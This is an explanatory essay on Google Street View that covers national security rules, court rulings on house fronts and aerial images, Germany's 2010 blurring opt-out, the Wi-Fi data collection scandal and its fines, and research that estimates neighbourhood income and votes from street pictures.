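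India resisted Street View the longest on security grounds. Google's cars began work in Bangalore in May 2011, and the police stopped them less than a month later. The service opened in India only in July 2022, after new rules had reserved street-level surveying for Indian companies. Google published pictures that two local firms had taken for it. Viewers see much the same thing whoever takes the pictures, so the rules seem to be more about controlling the data than about limiting what an attacker could see.

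Israel's government approved Street View in August 2011, after ministers considered whether attackers might use the images to choose targets. The conditions it announced were mostly about privacy. Google had to do further blurring on request and accept that Israelis could sue it in Israeli courts over the service, even though the American company ran it.

South Korea's dispute with Google has been mainly about maps. The country is still technically at war with North Korea, and it forbids the export of detailed map data without permission. Google wanted data at a scale of 1:5,000, where one centimetre represents 50 metres, and the government refused in 2007 and 2016. On 27 February 2026 it agreed, with conditions. Telecompaper's *Korea confirms Google has met map data export security conditions* lists the conditions as safeguards for coordinates and satellite images, data processing inside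 the country, and a procedure for security incidents. Google must also delete Street View pictures near military and security sites, or the government can suspend the permit, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea says Google has removed Korean coordinates from maps* (2026).

On 13 November 2026 the South Korean government said that Google had complied with its security requirements for high-precision map data, according to The Korea Times' *Google complies with Korea's security requirements for high-precision map data* (2026). Google Maps and Google Earth no longer show latitude and longitude for South Korean territory. Prokerala's *Google complies with S. Korea's security requirements for high-precision map data* (2026) adds that Google built a control system for the country that blocks any app update that might expose restricted coordinates. Google has also agreed to use satellite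 images that a government institute has edited first, and to put them online unaltered as soon as they arrive. Under the European privacy rulings, by contrast, Google decides how to blur its own pictures and a regulator checks the result.

This may add little safety. Anyone with a phone in Seoul can read their own coordinates from its GPS receiver, and other online maps still show them. Deleting the pictures around a base can also draw attention to it, as blurring does to a house. The Swiss court anticipated this problem for shelters, saying that a blur must not reveal why a place was blurred. The problem is easier to manage in a town with many blurred buildings than on a road with one missing stretch.

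### What the rulings agree on

The courts all allowed a company to photograph the street and the fronts of houses from a public road, and none prohibited Street View or required consent from everyone in a picture. Even the Swiss court, which found that Google had broken several data protection principles, let the service continue because it was useful to the public.

Each of them also judged privacy by what an ordinary passer-by could see. The Borings lost on privacy because a visitor could have seen their pool, the Argentine who complained about images of his home and car lost because anyone in the street could see them, and the man in Bragado won because nobody on the pavement could have seen him. A wall or fence that blocks the view therefore matters a great deal, and a company can't get around it by using a taller camera pole in Switzerland or Argentina. American courts haven't settled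 that point, because the Borings had no gate. The rule favours people who can afford a wall. People in flats with street-facing windows have the weakest claim, although the camera may come closer to their living rooms than to anyone else's.

Courts in Switzerland and Argentina agree that the law of the place where the car drove applies, even if the company processes and publishes the pictures abroad. In Switzerland, Google argued unsuccessfully that Swiss law did not apply because it published the pictures from the United States.

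All these rulings concern taking and publishing pictures. None of them decided what Google may do internally with pictures it took lawfully. The Swiss court came closest when it held that people must be able to tell, when the car takes a picture, what the picture is for. But the court was considering publication on a map, the only use the parties had argued about.

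## What happened when Germans could have their homes blurred?

From 2010, Google would blur a home in any of Germany's 20 largest cities before the picture went online if the owner or tenant asked, and they didn't have to give a reason. Elsewhere, people usually had to wait until the picture was public and then complain. The German opt-out came out of a dispute between regulators and Google over whether a photograph of a house reveals anything about the person who lives there, and it was based more on a promise by Google than on any statute.

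### Is a house front personal data?

On 18 September 2008 Thilo Weichert, who ran the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, told Google to stop photographing streets there. He objected mainly to the pictures of houses. Viewers could see the state of a house and garden, he argued, and draw conclusions about the residents' wealth, their social standing and how easy a burglary would be. Anyone in the world could do this for any purpose, and he considered that far more intrusive than a look from somebody standing in the street, whom the resident can see. He accepted that Google could publish pictures of passers-by once it had made them unrecognisable.

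Google's written reply, which Weichert passed on to the state parliament, began by denying that a picture of a house is personal data. German lawyers disagreed about when data relate to an identifiable person. Some thought it was enough if anybody could make the connection. Others, whom Google called the majority, thought the company holding the data had to be able to make it with reasonable effort. Google argued that its pictures met neither test. It said users could search for an address but not for a name, and the address brought up a stretch of street with many buildings, so they would have to know the house already or read the number on the wall. It also argued that because everybody lives somewhere, living in a particular house reveals nothing individual about a person.

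In 2008, Google wrote that it had no plans at the time to link each picture of a building automatically to its exact address. But that same year it started Ground Truth, the project that read house numbers off the same pictures for its maps.

As a fallback, Google relied on a provision of German law that let a company process generally accessible data unless the interests of the people concerned obviously outweighed its own. Google argued that people had no such interest in hiding what any passer-by could see, and that the law could hardly allow one way of looking at a public street and forbid another. On burglary, it quoted a former data protection commissioner of Lower Saxony, who had written in 1999 about City Server, an earlier database of building photographs. He argued that professional burglars would inspect the place themselves, because street pictures don't show the back of the house,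 which is the side that interests them. Google could no longer use this argument once it began showing the backs of houses from the air.

Google's best legal argument was that a householder's objection does not prove that she has an interest worth protecting, because otherwise the law's decision not to require consent would mean nothing. Regulators didn't accept this. At a meeting on 13 and 14 November 2008, the German authorities that supervise private companies resolved that pictures of houses with map coordinates are usually personal data, and that residents and owners must be able to stop publication by objecting. They also wanted companies to announce their drives early enough for people to object beforehand, and to hide house numbers as well as faces and number plates.

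The following June, the state's Interior Ministry gave a second legal view at the request of a committee of the Schleswig-Holstein parliament. The ministry counted passers-by, number plates and houses as personal data because it considered what internet users could find out, rather than what Google could. It still thought the service lawful if Google made the pictures anonymous. Its position on objections was closer to Google's than to the regulators'. It read the Federal Data Protection Act as requiring a householder to give reasons from her own situation that outweighed Google's, and it saw no legal duty for Google to tell her that she could object.

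On that reading, the statute gave nobody an unconditional veto. Google granted one anyway, in talks with the regulator in Hamburg, where it has its German head office. In June 2009 it promised to take objections before publication, set up an online link for them, keep a record of each one until it had deleted the data, and apply them to the raw imagery too. In return, the regulator took no legal action. The bargain may have been sensible for both sides, since neither could be sure of winning in court, but it meant that the details of the opt-out depended on what Google had agreed to do.

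The ministry attached a note from the state's justice ministry on whether taking the Street View pictures was a crime. German criminal law protects people from pictures that violate their most intimate sphere while they are at home or in a place specially protected from view. A garden can qualify if it has a high, impenetrable hedge. Photographing only a house is never an offence under this provision, even over a hedge. Google's cars in the state carried their cameras 2.5 metres up, high enough to see over many hedges, but the photographer has to act deliberately, so accidentally photographing someone like the naked policeman in Bragado would probably not have led to a conviction.

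### A quarter of a million objections

In August 2010 Google announced that it would open Street View in Germany's 20 largest cities before the end of the year. Householders could ask by letter or online form to have their homes blurred, and Google posted a code to the address to check that the person asking lived there. Google first gave them four weeks, then extended the deadline to 15 October. The plan drew wide publicity, and Ilse Aigner, the consumer protection minister, and Guido Westerwelle, the foreign minister, both said they would have their homes blurred.

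Google counted objections from 244,237 households, or 2.89% of the roughly 8.5 million in the 20 cities. It warned that it would fail to blur some of the houses, partly because some addresses on the forms were unclear. The pictures went online that November.

Fewer than 3% of households asked for blurring. Ignorance can't explain much of this low share, because ministers and newspapers had discussed Street View heavily for two months. But the other 97% didn't necessarily approve. Most people leave a default alone, and opting out meant the nuisance of filling in a form and waiting for a letter. If Google had needed each household's consent, far fewer than 97% would probably have bothered to give it, so the opt-out rate reflects the default as well as attitudes to privacy.

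Counting households also understates how much of a city was blurred. When a single tenant objected, Google blurred the whole building, since all its tenants share the same front. The next table shows the effect if each household objected with a probability of 2.89%, independently of its neighbours.

| Households in the building | Chance that at least one objects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 4 | 11% |
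| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 44% |

The true shares for large buildings were probably lower, because neighbours influence one another and objections would have clustered in some buildings. Even so, a block of 20 flats might have been blurred because of one objector, while the other 19 households didn't mind or wanted customers to find the shop on the ground floor. The opt-out lets people in a detached house decide about their own home, but in a block of flats it lets any one tenant have the whole building blurred, and the others can't override it.

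They can't reverse the blurring later either, because Google deletes the original images. Google has required proof of address since July 2026, which stops strangers from requesting a blur, but neighbours in the same building still can. The proof shows that the applicant gets post there but doesn't show whether the other residents agree. Saxony-Anhalt's data protection commissioner confirms that applicants still don't have to give a reason.

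Blurring a house may also remove a picture that other people could use. In listing the benefits of Street View for the Schleswig-Holstein parliament, Google said that rescue workers had used it after the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, to see what collapsed houses had looked like and where their entrances had been. Blurred pictures would not have helped them, and householders are unlikely to consider this use when they request blurring. Such uses are rare, though, and a city could keep its own photographs for emergencies without publishing them.

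Jens Best, an internet activist who opposed the blurring, recruited volunteers to photograph the blurred houses from the street and put the pictures online. The opt-out covered only what Google published, and German copyright law generally allows people to publish such photographs. In Essen, soon after the launch, people threw eggs at several blurred houses and left notes reading "Google's cool".

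The total of 244,237 doesn't show who objected. A well-off owner worried about burglars and a tenant who disliked Google each count once, although they had different reasons and hid very different amounts of street. This matters to anyone who uses the images to measure neighbourhoods, because the blurred buildings may not be a random sample.

### Google wins in court and stops anyway

Google could have expected to do well in a court case over house fronts. In January 2010 the Cologne Regional Court had ruled on a local website that combined a map of the city with photographs of its buildings, which users could look up by address. Moos, in *Court ruling on privacy aspects of geo-information Internet platform*, explains that the judges considered the address and photograph together to be personal data about the residents, rejecting the argument Google had made in 2008. But they allowed the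 site to publish them without consent, under a privilege that German data protection law gave to the media.

Street View probably could not have used the same privilege. The Cologne judges considered the site journalistic because its photographs appeared with descriptions of buildings, historical information and other material. That distinguished it from a website where pupils rated their teachers, to which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had refused the privilege. Street View has much less editorial content of that kind.

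The first ruling on Street View came from Berlin, where a homeowner sought an injunction to stop Google from photographing her house and family. The Berlin Regional Court refused in September 2010, and the Kammergericht, the city's higher regional court, rejected her appeal that October. The judges held that photographing a house front from the street was lawful. They would have viewed pictures taken over a hedge or into the rooms differently, but she hadn't shown that Google was going to take any.

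This followed a 2003 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice that photographing a property from a public place doesn't normally infringe the owner's personality right, because the pictures show only the side that faces outwards. In the same ruling, the court treated using a ladder, telephoto lens or aircraft to see past an obstacle as an intrusion. Under this case law, Germans had hardly any right to keep their house fronts out of Street View, and courts would have ordered far fewer than the quarter of a million blurs that were made.

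The Berlin decision became public in March 2011. A month later, Google said it would not publish any new Street View pictures of Germany, though its cars would keep collecting street names and road signs for its maps. As in Greece and Austria, the service stalled just after Google's legal position had improved. Google didn't give the opt-out as its reason, but taking new pictures would have meant another round of announcements, forms, posted codes and blurring by hand. Hamburg's regulator was also still investigating the data the cars had recorded from Wi-Fi networks.

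The existing pictures stayed up for another twelve years. Most had been taken in 2008 and 2009, so by the end Street View still showed the area around Berlin's central station as largely waste ground. Outside the 20 cities and a few smaller places, it had only what users had uploaded. In the long run this seems a larger loss to the public than the blurring, and it affected the 97% who hadn't objected. It also left a gap in Google's archive of Germany that no later drive could fill.

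In July 2023 Google replaced the old pictures with new ones and began to cover more of the country. The old blurs were not carried over, so people who had objected in 2010 had to object again if they still wanted their homes blurred. They could write to Google by post or email before publication, or use the link in Street View afterwards. Google doesn't seem to have published a count of objections as exact as the one in 2010, so the two rounds are difficult to compare, but the relaunch caused much less argument. Thirteen years of smartphones, and of similar pictures from nearly every neighbouring country, had presumably made the service seem more ordinary. Some people who still objected may also not have known that their earlier objection had lapsed.

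### The garden behind the house

The opt-out applied only to pictures taken from the street. Google Earth and Google Maps also show many cities as 3D models, which Google makes from aerial and satellite photographs. Users can tilt and turn these models to look into gardens that are hidden from the street. German householders could have the front of their house blurred, but they had no comparable procedure for the back, which they had often tried to keep out of view.

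On 11 June 2020 the Itzehoe Regional Court, in Schleswig-Holstein, rejected a homeowner's attempt to make Google blur his property in Google Earth. Erxleben, in *Verdict*, reports that the judges saw no people or details of family life in the picture, and noted that when they entered the address, the marker landed between four plots. They also feared that blurring on request would make Google Earth unusable. Germany's experience with Street View gives some reason to doubt this, since nearly a quarter of a million objections had left gaps in the service but had not made it useless.

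The Frankfurt Regional Court reached the opposite result on 24 September 2026. *Hausherr schlägt Google Earth* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the claimant as the managing director of a large estate agency who appears in public for his work but keeps his family life private. He had already had his house blurred in Street View and in Apple's Look Around. Google Earth and Google Maps still let anyone view his fenced property from every angle, including the part behind the house.

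Google argued, much as it had to regulators in 2008, that users could search for places but not for people, that the intrusion was slight, and that the public had an interest in information. It added that forming a picture of the world was one of humanity's oldest needs. The judges accepted that exploring the world on a screen was a legitimate wish. According to *Urteil*, a report by the news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, they nevertheless thought that it amounted to curiosity or to dishonest aims such as preparing a burglary, neither of which justified entering somebody's private retreat.

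That understates the users' reasons, since some want to buy a house or check where a roof could take solar panels. But the court's narrower point, that Google's stated purposes didn't require a view of one man's garden, is harder to answer. Google had cited town planning, environmental planning and geography lessons. The judges considered blurring on request a milder remedy than banning the service, and noted that Google already did it elsewhere. Google's 2009 promise so became evidence that blurring a home on request was reasonable.

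The Frankfurt judges also disagreed with the Itzehoe court about what a picture reveals. The Itzehoe court had considered the data in isolation, but the Frankfurt judges reasoned that people now combine such data with other sources, including with AI, and can work out from an address who lives there and how. In their view, a company that collects and supplies data is responsible for the combinations it can foresee, so it didn't matter that Google didn't publish the residents' names. This is close to Weichert's argument of 2008, which is more convincing now that software can combine the data. By the same reasoning, a picture of a house front, and not only of a garden, can reveal a good deal, although the court based its ruling on the parts of the property hidden from public view.

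The lack of notice also mattered. Nobody announces the flights and residents don't notice them, so they can't cover anything up beforehand. The judges even called this spying, which seems too strong a word for a company that photographs a whole city from a great height without picking anyone out. But the practical complaint is sound, because a hedge is a fairly clear sign that someone wants privacy, and it doesn't block a camera overhead.

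The claimant didn't have to show that his wealth put him at special risk of burglary. The judges held that everybody has a right to a private retreat, whatever their status, and that making people prove a particular need for protection would contradict the idea of a personality right. Like the Street View opt-out, and unlike the Interior Ministry's 2009 reading of the law, the ruling doesn't require people to give reasons.

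In November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice allowed a magazine to print an aerial picture of a former Formula 1 driver's holiday villa. It considered the intrusion minor because the picture showed only the edge of the property and came from a sales brochure, and it found that the press had a legitimate interest in a famous man. Pfitzer explains that the Frankfurt court later applied the same criteria but reached the opposite conclusion, because the claimant wasn't famous, no journalism was involved and the pictures had been obtained secretly.

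The ruling is also in tension with the position of Hamburg's data protection authority, which had reported that Google must blur house fronts on request but need not blur its 3D aerial views. Formally, both can stand for now, because the Frankfurt court relied on the personality right and left open whether data protection law would have given the claimant the same result.

Google can appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt. Hesse (2026) notes in *Google Maps und Earth* that the judgment applies only to this property and doesn't ban aerial pictures of private land in general. Other owners who want the same would have to persuade Google or sue. Pfitzer expects the ruling to pressure map companies to set up a procedure for such requests, and thinks property websites and firms that sell drone pictures might have to meet the same standard.

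## What did the cars record besides pictures?

While Google was negotiating with Hamburg's data protection authority over pictures of houses, its cars were also recording the wireless networks inside them. Google hadn't mentioned this in the talks, which went back to 2009, and the authority learned of it in April 2010. The authority's questions led Google to discover that the cars had also saved some of what people were sending over those networks.

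### Why a mapping car listens for Wi-Fi

A phone needs its location to give directions or find a nearby restaurant. Satellite positioning can be slow, and it works badly or not at all indoors and under trees. Hamburg's data protection commissioner describes an alternative that uses Wi-Fi in his activity report (Caspar (2012), in *23. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz*). The phone sends a list of the networks it can receive to a company that has a database of networks and their positions, and the company works out the phone's location. This still works if some of the networks are switched off. A car that already drives down every street with a GPS receiver can collect the data for such a database at little extra cost.

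The cars recorded each Wi-Fi network's name, which its owner can choose, and its MAC address, a hardware number that the router's manufacturer assigns. They also recorded the radio channel, the signal strength and whether the network was encrypted. Routers normally broadcast their network names and MAC addresses, even when the network has a password, so that devices can find them.

Payload data is the content that people send and receive over a network, such as emails, passwords and web pages. Wi-Fi carries it in packets, each with a header that contains addresses. The security blog Errata Security (2010) gives an example where the header held the MAC address that Google wanted and the rest of the packet contained the address of a web page somebody was visiting, so a program that saved the whole packet would save both. Networks with a password encrypt the payload, but on an open network anyone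 in range can read it unless the website encrypts it, which many sites did not do in 2010.

### From denial to admission

On 22 April 2010 the Hamburg and federal data protection commissioners publicly criticised the recording of Wi-Fi networks and demanded that Google stop. Google replied that anyone could receive the signals and that they weren't personal data, much as it had argued about house fronts. The Hamburg commissioner then asked Google's management for a written explanation and announced an inspection of the recording equipment.

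History of Information's *Google Acknowledges that it Collected Wi-Fi Information* reproduces a Q&A that Google published on 27 April. In it, Google said that the cars collected photographs, Wi-Fi network information and 3D building shapes, and that "Google does not collect or store payload data". Google said it hadn't told regulators about the Wi-Fi work because the work was unrelated to Street View and other organisations already did the same, but it conceded that more openness would have been better.

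On 5 May Hamburg asked to audit the Wi-Fi data. Nine days later Google withdrew its denial in *WiFi data collection* (2010). It said that an engineer on an experimental project had written code in 2006 that sampled all kinds of Wi-Fi data, and that the team that later used the cars to collect network names and addresses had included this code in its software, although the project's leaders "did not want, and had no intention of using, payload data". Google grounded the cars, isolated the data and stopped collecting Wi-Fi data from cars altogether. By July it had removed the Wi-Fi equipment, according to its *Street View driving update* (2010).

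Google also said that it would typically have only fragments, because the cars were moving and their receivers changed channel about five times a second. But at 20 megabits per second, a plausible speed for the time, a Wi-Fi network can carry half a megabyte in a fifth of a second, enough for dozens of plain-text emails. Canada's privacy commissioner found complete emails, passwords and a list of people with certain medical conditions, with their telephone numbers. That October, Google admitted that it had captured some entire emails and passwords.

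The cars probably caught little or nothing from most households, since somebody had to be using an open network as a car passed. But the cars had driven through more than 30 countries, so even a small chance per household produced a lot of private messages.

### What the engineer wrote, and who knew

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began investigating in late 2010. It published its findings in April 2012 with long passages blacked out, and Google soon released a version that hid only people's names. The Los Angeles Times' *Google releases FCC report on Street View probe* gives the fullest account of this version.

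The engineer was working on Street View as a side project and wanted to see whether data from unencrypted networks could be useful in other Google products. In October 2006 the whole Street View team received a design document in which he wrote that Google would be logging payload data. Its privacy section, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google Knew StreetView was Snooping on WiFi Data*, described a typical concern, that Google was "logging user traffic along with sufficient data to precisely triangulate their position". He dismissed the concern because the cars would not stay near any one user for long and users of Google's services would never see the raw data. He also put talking to a Google lawyer on his to-do list, but nobody made sure that he did.

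Many colleagues of the engineer who wrote the code had a chance to notice that it collected payload data. According to the FCC report, as excerpted in Computerwoche's *Google posts FCC report about Street View*, one engineer checked the code line by line for bugs, another modified it, and five installed it in the cars. The engineer who wrote it also told two colleagues about the payload data, one of them a senior manager. Yet the project's managers all said they hadn't known. Some said they had never read the design document, and one had approved it before it was written.

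The engineer once searched the data for frequently visited websites, thinking they might show how much people used Google's search engine. He dropped the idea after a member of the search quality team told him it had no value. *Denials over Google Street View* (The New York Times, 2012) quotes Google's April 2011 assurance to the FCC that nobody had benefited from its use of the data "in any way". That may be literally true, because nothing came of the search, but it omits that an employee had looked for a use.

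Google has always called the collection a mistake. Its privacy counsel told the British regulator in 2012 that managers had missed or misunderstood "red flags" and that nobody had briefed a senior manager, according to CIO's *Google 'surprised' by revived UK Street View investigation*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, argues in *FCC Investigation of Google Street View* that Google intercepted the data intentionally, for business purposes, and that many supervisors and engineers had reviewed the code and design documents.

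The record supports part of each account. The FCC attributed the collection to a "deliberate software design decision" by the engineer, who had a business use in mind. That rules out, at least for him, Errata Security's early explanation that Google wanted only the addresses and collected the rest by accident. The same explanation may still account for why colleagues who read the code missed the significance of saving whole packets. Google's claim that no senior manager had been briefed is hard to reconcile with the FCC's finding that the engineer told one. But there is no evidence that Google's leadership planned to collect payload data or that any product used it.

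The engineer refused to testify, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, so the FCC never heard his side. *Google's Wardriving* (2012), a legal scholar's post on the blog The Laboratorium, argues that he had thought about privacy more than most programmers do, and blames the managers who failed to follow up. I find this reading the most convincing, because an engineer who isn't a lawyer may misjudge the law, and Google had a review process that should have caught the error, but nobody used it properly.

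### Fines and settlements

The sums Google paid were tiny for a company of its size. The last column of the table shows roughly how long Google took to earn each amount. The Christian Science Monitor's *Germany fines Google 140,000 euros for Street View data breach* gives Google's 2012 revenue as $50 billion, and every row but the last uses that figure. The last row uses the 2019 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was about $162 billion.

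| Date | Case | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Fine by the French data protection authority | €100,000 (about $140,000) | 1½ minutes |
| April 2012 | FCC fine for impeding its inquiry | $25,000 | 16 seconds |
| March 2013 | Settlement with 38 US states and the District of Columbia | $7 million | 1¼ hours |
| April 2013 | Fine by Hamburg's data protection authority | €145,000 (about $189,000) | 2 minutes |
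| 2019, upheld in 2021 | Settlement of *Joffe v. Google*, a class action | $13 million | 42 minutes |

The FCC fined Google only for its conduct during the investigation. EPIC quotes the FCC's complaints that Google delayed searching for emails, failed to identify employees and withheld confirmation that its answers were complete. Google paid the fine but disputed the complaints, and blamed the FCC for the delays in a 17-page letter, according to *Google blasts FCC handling of 'Street View' probe* (2012).

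The FCC imposed no penalty for the interception. According to Dark Reading's *FCC slaps Google with a $25,000 fine for obstructing its investigation*, it found no clear precedent for applying the Communications Act of 1934 to Wi-Fi and could not settle important facts without the engineer's testimony. The Federal Trade Commission had closed its own inquiry in October 2010, and the Justice Department decided in May 2011 not to prosecute. Google took these outcomes as confirmation that it had broken no law, but the FCC had left that question unresolved. EPIC also objects that the FCC relied on Google's statements instead of examining the intercepted data.

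European regulators fined Google for collecting the Wi-Fi data. The French authority's €100,000 fine was the largest it had ever imposed, and it cited the gravity of the violations and the economic advantage Google had gained. Hamburg's regulator had to wait to impose a fine until prosecutors dropped a criminal case in November 2012. Its fine was close to the legal maximum of €150,000 for negligence, according to Inside Privacy's *Google fined by German data protection authority over WiFi data collection*. Johannes Caspar, the commissioner, called the case one of the most serious he knew of and said that Google's internal controls must have failed badly, so the small fine reflected the legal limit more than his view of the offence. Under the GDPR, which took effect five years later, companies can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide annual revenue for the most serious violations, which would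 have been about $2 billion for Google in 2012.

### Joffe v. Google

The class action, filed in 2010, depended on whether the law lets anyone intercept unencrypted Wi-Fi traffic. The US Wiretap Act generally forbids people to intercept electronic communications, but it makes an exception for radio communications that aren't scrambled or encrypted. Google argued that Wi-Fi is radio, so the exception covered its cars. In September 2013 the Ninth Circuit appeals court disagreed, holding that "radio communication" in the act means mainly audio broadcasts, not data sent over a home network. The Supreme Court declined to hear Google's appeal in 2014, and the case went ahead.

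The plaintiffs then had to show that the cars had recorded them in particular. Experts spent three years checking the data for 18 named plaintiffs, out of an estimated 60 million people in the class. The court concluded that claims from everyone else would be guesswork and that checking them would cost too much. The $13 million came to about 22 cents a person, so what was left after lawyers' fees and payments to the named plaintiffs went to nine groups that work on internet privacy. Google also had to destroy the payload data.

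David Lowery, a member of the class, objected that the people Google had recorded would get nothing. The Ninth Circuit upheld the settlement in December 2021, reasoning that class members benefited indirectly from the work of the privacy groups and from the restrictions on Google. The American Bar Association notes that those restrictions largely repeated what Google had already promised the states, adding only two more years of obligations and some extra educational material online.

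Bridget Bade, the judge who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote a separate one criticising the practice the court had upheld (Bade (2021), in *In re Google Inc. Street View Litig*). She doubted that paying uninjured third parties benefits the people who were harmed, and worried that such settlements amount to civil fines paid to lawyers and outside groups. Her criticism seems fair, but the alternative in this case may have been no payment, because the people in the class had no way of knowing whether a passing car had picked up their emails.

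### What the cars collect now

Google didn't need its cars to keep the location database up to date. When a phone requests its location, it sends a list of nearby networks, which Google can use to update the database. Ending the collection from cars therefore had less effect on what Google knew about household networks than on how it gathered the data.

European regulators concluded in 2011 that a router's MAC address combined with its location is personal data, and that the owner must be able to object. That November Google began letting owners opt out by adding "_nomap" to the end of the network's name. Google told the Hamburg authority that it would remove such networks from the location database but record them in a separate list of objections. As with blurred houses, the householder has to act, and anyone nearby who looks at the list of Wi-Fi networks can see the objection.

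The cars still carry lasers for Google's 3D model of the street. The camera Google introduced in 2022 can carry an optional laser scanner to capture details such as lane markings and potholes. Apple's cars use lasers too. Laser scans are less revealing than photographs because they mostly record shapes and distances rather than faces.

Some Street View cars have also measured air pollution. In Oakland, California, researchers led by the environmental engineer Joshua Apte fitted Street View cars with fast sensors and had them driven repeatedly along every street in a 30-square-kilometre area. Their maps, published in 2017, showed that levels of pollutants such as nitrogen dioxide and soot could differ five- to eightfold within one block. A city's few fixed monitoring stations can't show differences over such short distances. Other Street View cars have carried sensors that detect methane leaking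 from gas pipes.

These readings describe places rather than people, so they raise few privacy questions, though they could affect house values. Google and its research partners have published pollution maps, so residents can see the results and argue about them. Google mostly keeps the laser scans inside the company.

However, the public can't tell from a list of sensors what the software saves. In April 2010 Google correctly listed cameras, lasers and Wi-Fi equipment, and was wrong only about which part of the Wi-Fi signal it was storing. Its managers apparently believed the denial. The error came to light because a regulator asked to examine the stored data, and a regulator checking today's cars would have to do the same.

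## How do researchers turn street pictures into facts about a neighbourhood?

Street View photographs have become a research source in many fields. At first, researchers looked at every street themselves, filling in a checklist at a desk instead of walking the neighbourhood with it. *How green are the streets?*, a study of Chinese city centres, mentions several projects of this kind. One observed the neighbourhoods where children lived and found Street View reliable and cheap, and another looked for visible signs of gentrification.

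Urban computer vision, the use of image-analysis models to measure or judge cities from photographs, removes that limit. Researchers have used it to count visible things, such as trees and pavements, and to estimate things a picture doesn't show, such as income, votes and illness. The estimates need much more checking than the counts.

### From a road map to a table of numbers

A project starts with a road map, on which a program marks points at regular intervals. In *Cross-View Urban Sensing*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a point every 100 metres along the roads of four Southeast Asian cities. In *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup*, Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017) laid a grid of points 25 metres apart over each of 200 American cities and kept those within 12.5 metres of a road. Google's cars take pictures every few metres, so both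 teams used only a fraction of the available pictures.

For each point, the program requests a picture by giving the position, the direction of the view and its width. Four 90-degree views side by side cover the full circle. Gebru and colleagues used six at each point, so theirs overlapped.

Some pictures are unsuitable. In *Urban visual intelligence* (2023), Fan, Zhang and colleagues dropped those taken before 2016, between November and February, or on major highways. They also dropped any picture with no pixels of pavement, because the car had probably been somewhere pedestrians don't go.

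A computer vision model then turns each picture into numbers. *ZenSVI* (Ito, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on free software for this kind of work, describes three main methods. Object detection draws a box around each car, person or sign, so that a program can count them. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel by what it shows, such as tree, road or building, so that a program can measure how much of the view each one fills. Image classification gives the whole picture one label, such as "residential".

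Researchers then combine the points in each area. Fan and colleagues averaged their measurements over census tracts, which have about 4,100 residents each in their New York data, and over smaller block groups of about 1,400. They left out areas with 20 or fewer panoramas, since so few pictures may not be typical of the area.

To estimate something the pictures don't show directly, researchers need areas where a survey has already measured it. They fit a statistical model that weights each visual feature so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the survey's figure. They then apply the model to areas left out of the fitting and compare its estimates with the survey's figures. A common score is R², the share of the variation between areas that the estimates account for. A score of 100% means every estimate was right, and 0% means the model did no better than giving every area the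 average.

### The green view index

The green view index is the share of a street view that consists of vegetation. Researchers first calculated it from large numbers of Street View pictures in Hartford, Connecticut, according to *Do street-level scene perceptions affect housing prices in Chinese megacities?* For example, if a program requests four views at one point, each with 400,000 pixels, and a segmentation model labels the vegetation in them, the index for that point is the number of vegetation pixels divided by 1.6 million.

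| View | Vegetation pixels | All pixels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, along the road | 120,000 | 400,000 | 30% |
| Right, towards a terrace with one small tree | 40,000 | 400,000 | 10% |
| Behind, along the road | 100,000 | 400,000 | 25% |
| Left, towards a park | 260,000 | 400,000 | 65% |
| All four | 520,000 | 1,600,000 | 32.5% |

The index at this point is 520,000 divided by 1,600,000, or 32.5%. Because the views are the same size, this equals the average of the four shares. If the area has two other points, with indexes of 12% and 5.5%, its score is the average of the three, about 16.7%.

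The index measures what fills the view, not how many trees there are. A tree twice as far from the camera fills about a quarter as many pixels. Because the camera is on the road, it captures less of a canopy over the pavement than a pedestrian underneath would see. Season also affects the index. Fan and colleagues excluded four winter months, but their rule still allows pictures of Boston and Chicago from March, when most street trees there are bare.

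Despite these flaws, the index measures something visible in the picture, so anyone can check it by looking. The Hartford researchers combined it with census data and found that wealthy residents were more likely than poor ones to have greenery in view. Because the information about wealth came from the census, they didn't need a model to guess who was rich.

### Cars, incomes and votes

Gebru and colleagues used a model to estimate from street pictures who was rich. They wanted a cheaper and faster complement to the American Community Survey, which costs the US Census Bureau about $250 million a year and can be several years out of date for small places. They looked at cars because more than 90% of American households own one, and which car they choose depends on money, family size and taste.

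Gebru and colleagues collected 50 million Street View images, mostly in the second half of 2013. A detector found 22 million vehicles in them, about 8% of all those in the United States. A neural network then sorted each vehicle into one of 2,657 categories, some as narrow as one model from a particular range of years. It had learned the categories from both labelled Street View pictures and online car adverts, where sellers had already stated what the car was. The sorting took two weeks. They calculate that an expert spending ten seconds on each image would have needed more than 15 years.

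The network named the exact category of vehicle only 33% of the time, but it got the make right 66% of the time and distinguished American cars from foreign ones 88% of the time. This was accurate enough for the researchers' purpose, because the network mostly confused similar vehicles, such as coupes and sedans, and random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of cars. Consistent errors did little harm, because the statistical model was trained on counts that contained the same errors.

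Gebru and colleagues described each area with 88 numbers, including the average price and fuel economy of its cars and the share belonging to each body type and each of 58 makes. They fitted a model to census and election data from counties whose names begin with A, B or C, which contained 35 of the cities, and used it to estimate the figures for the other 165. The table gives the correlation between their estimates and the official figures, and its square, which is roughly the share of variation that the estimates capture.

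| Quantity | Correlation | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Median household income, by city | 0.82 | 67% |
| Black share of residents, by city | 0.81 | 66% |
| Share with a graduate degree, by city | 0.70 | 49% |
| Share who didn't finish high school, by city | 0.54 | 29% |
| 2008 presidential vote, by city | 0.73 | 53% |
| 2008 presidential vote, by precinct (about 1,000 people) | 0.57 | 32% |

The study's most quoted result uses only two of the 88 numbers. A city with more sedans than pickup trucks had an 88% chance of having voted Democratic, and a city with more pickups had an 82% chance of having voted Republican.

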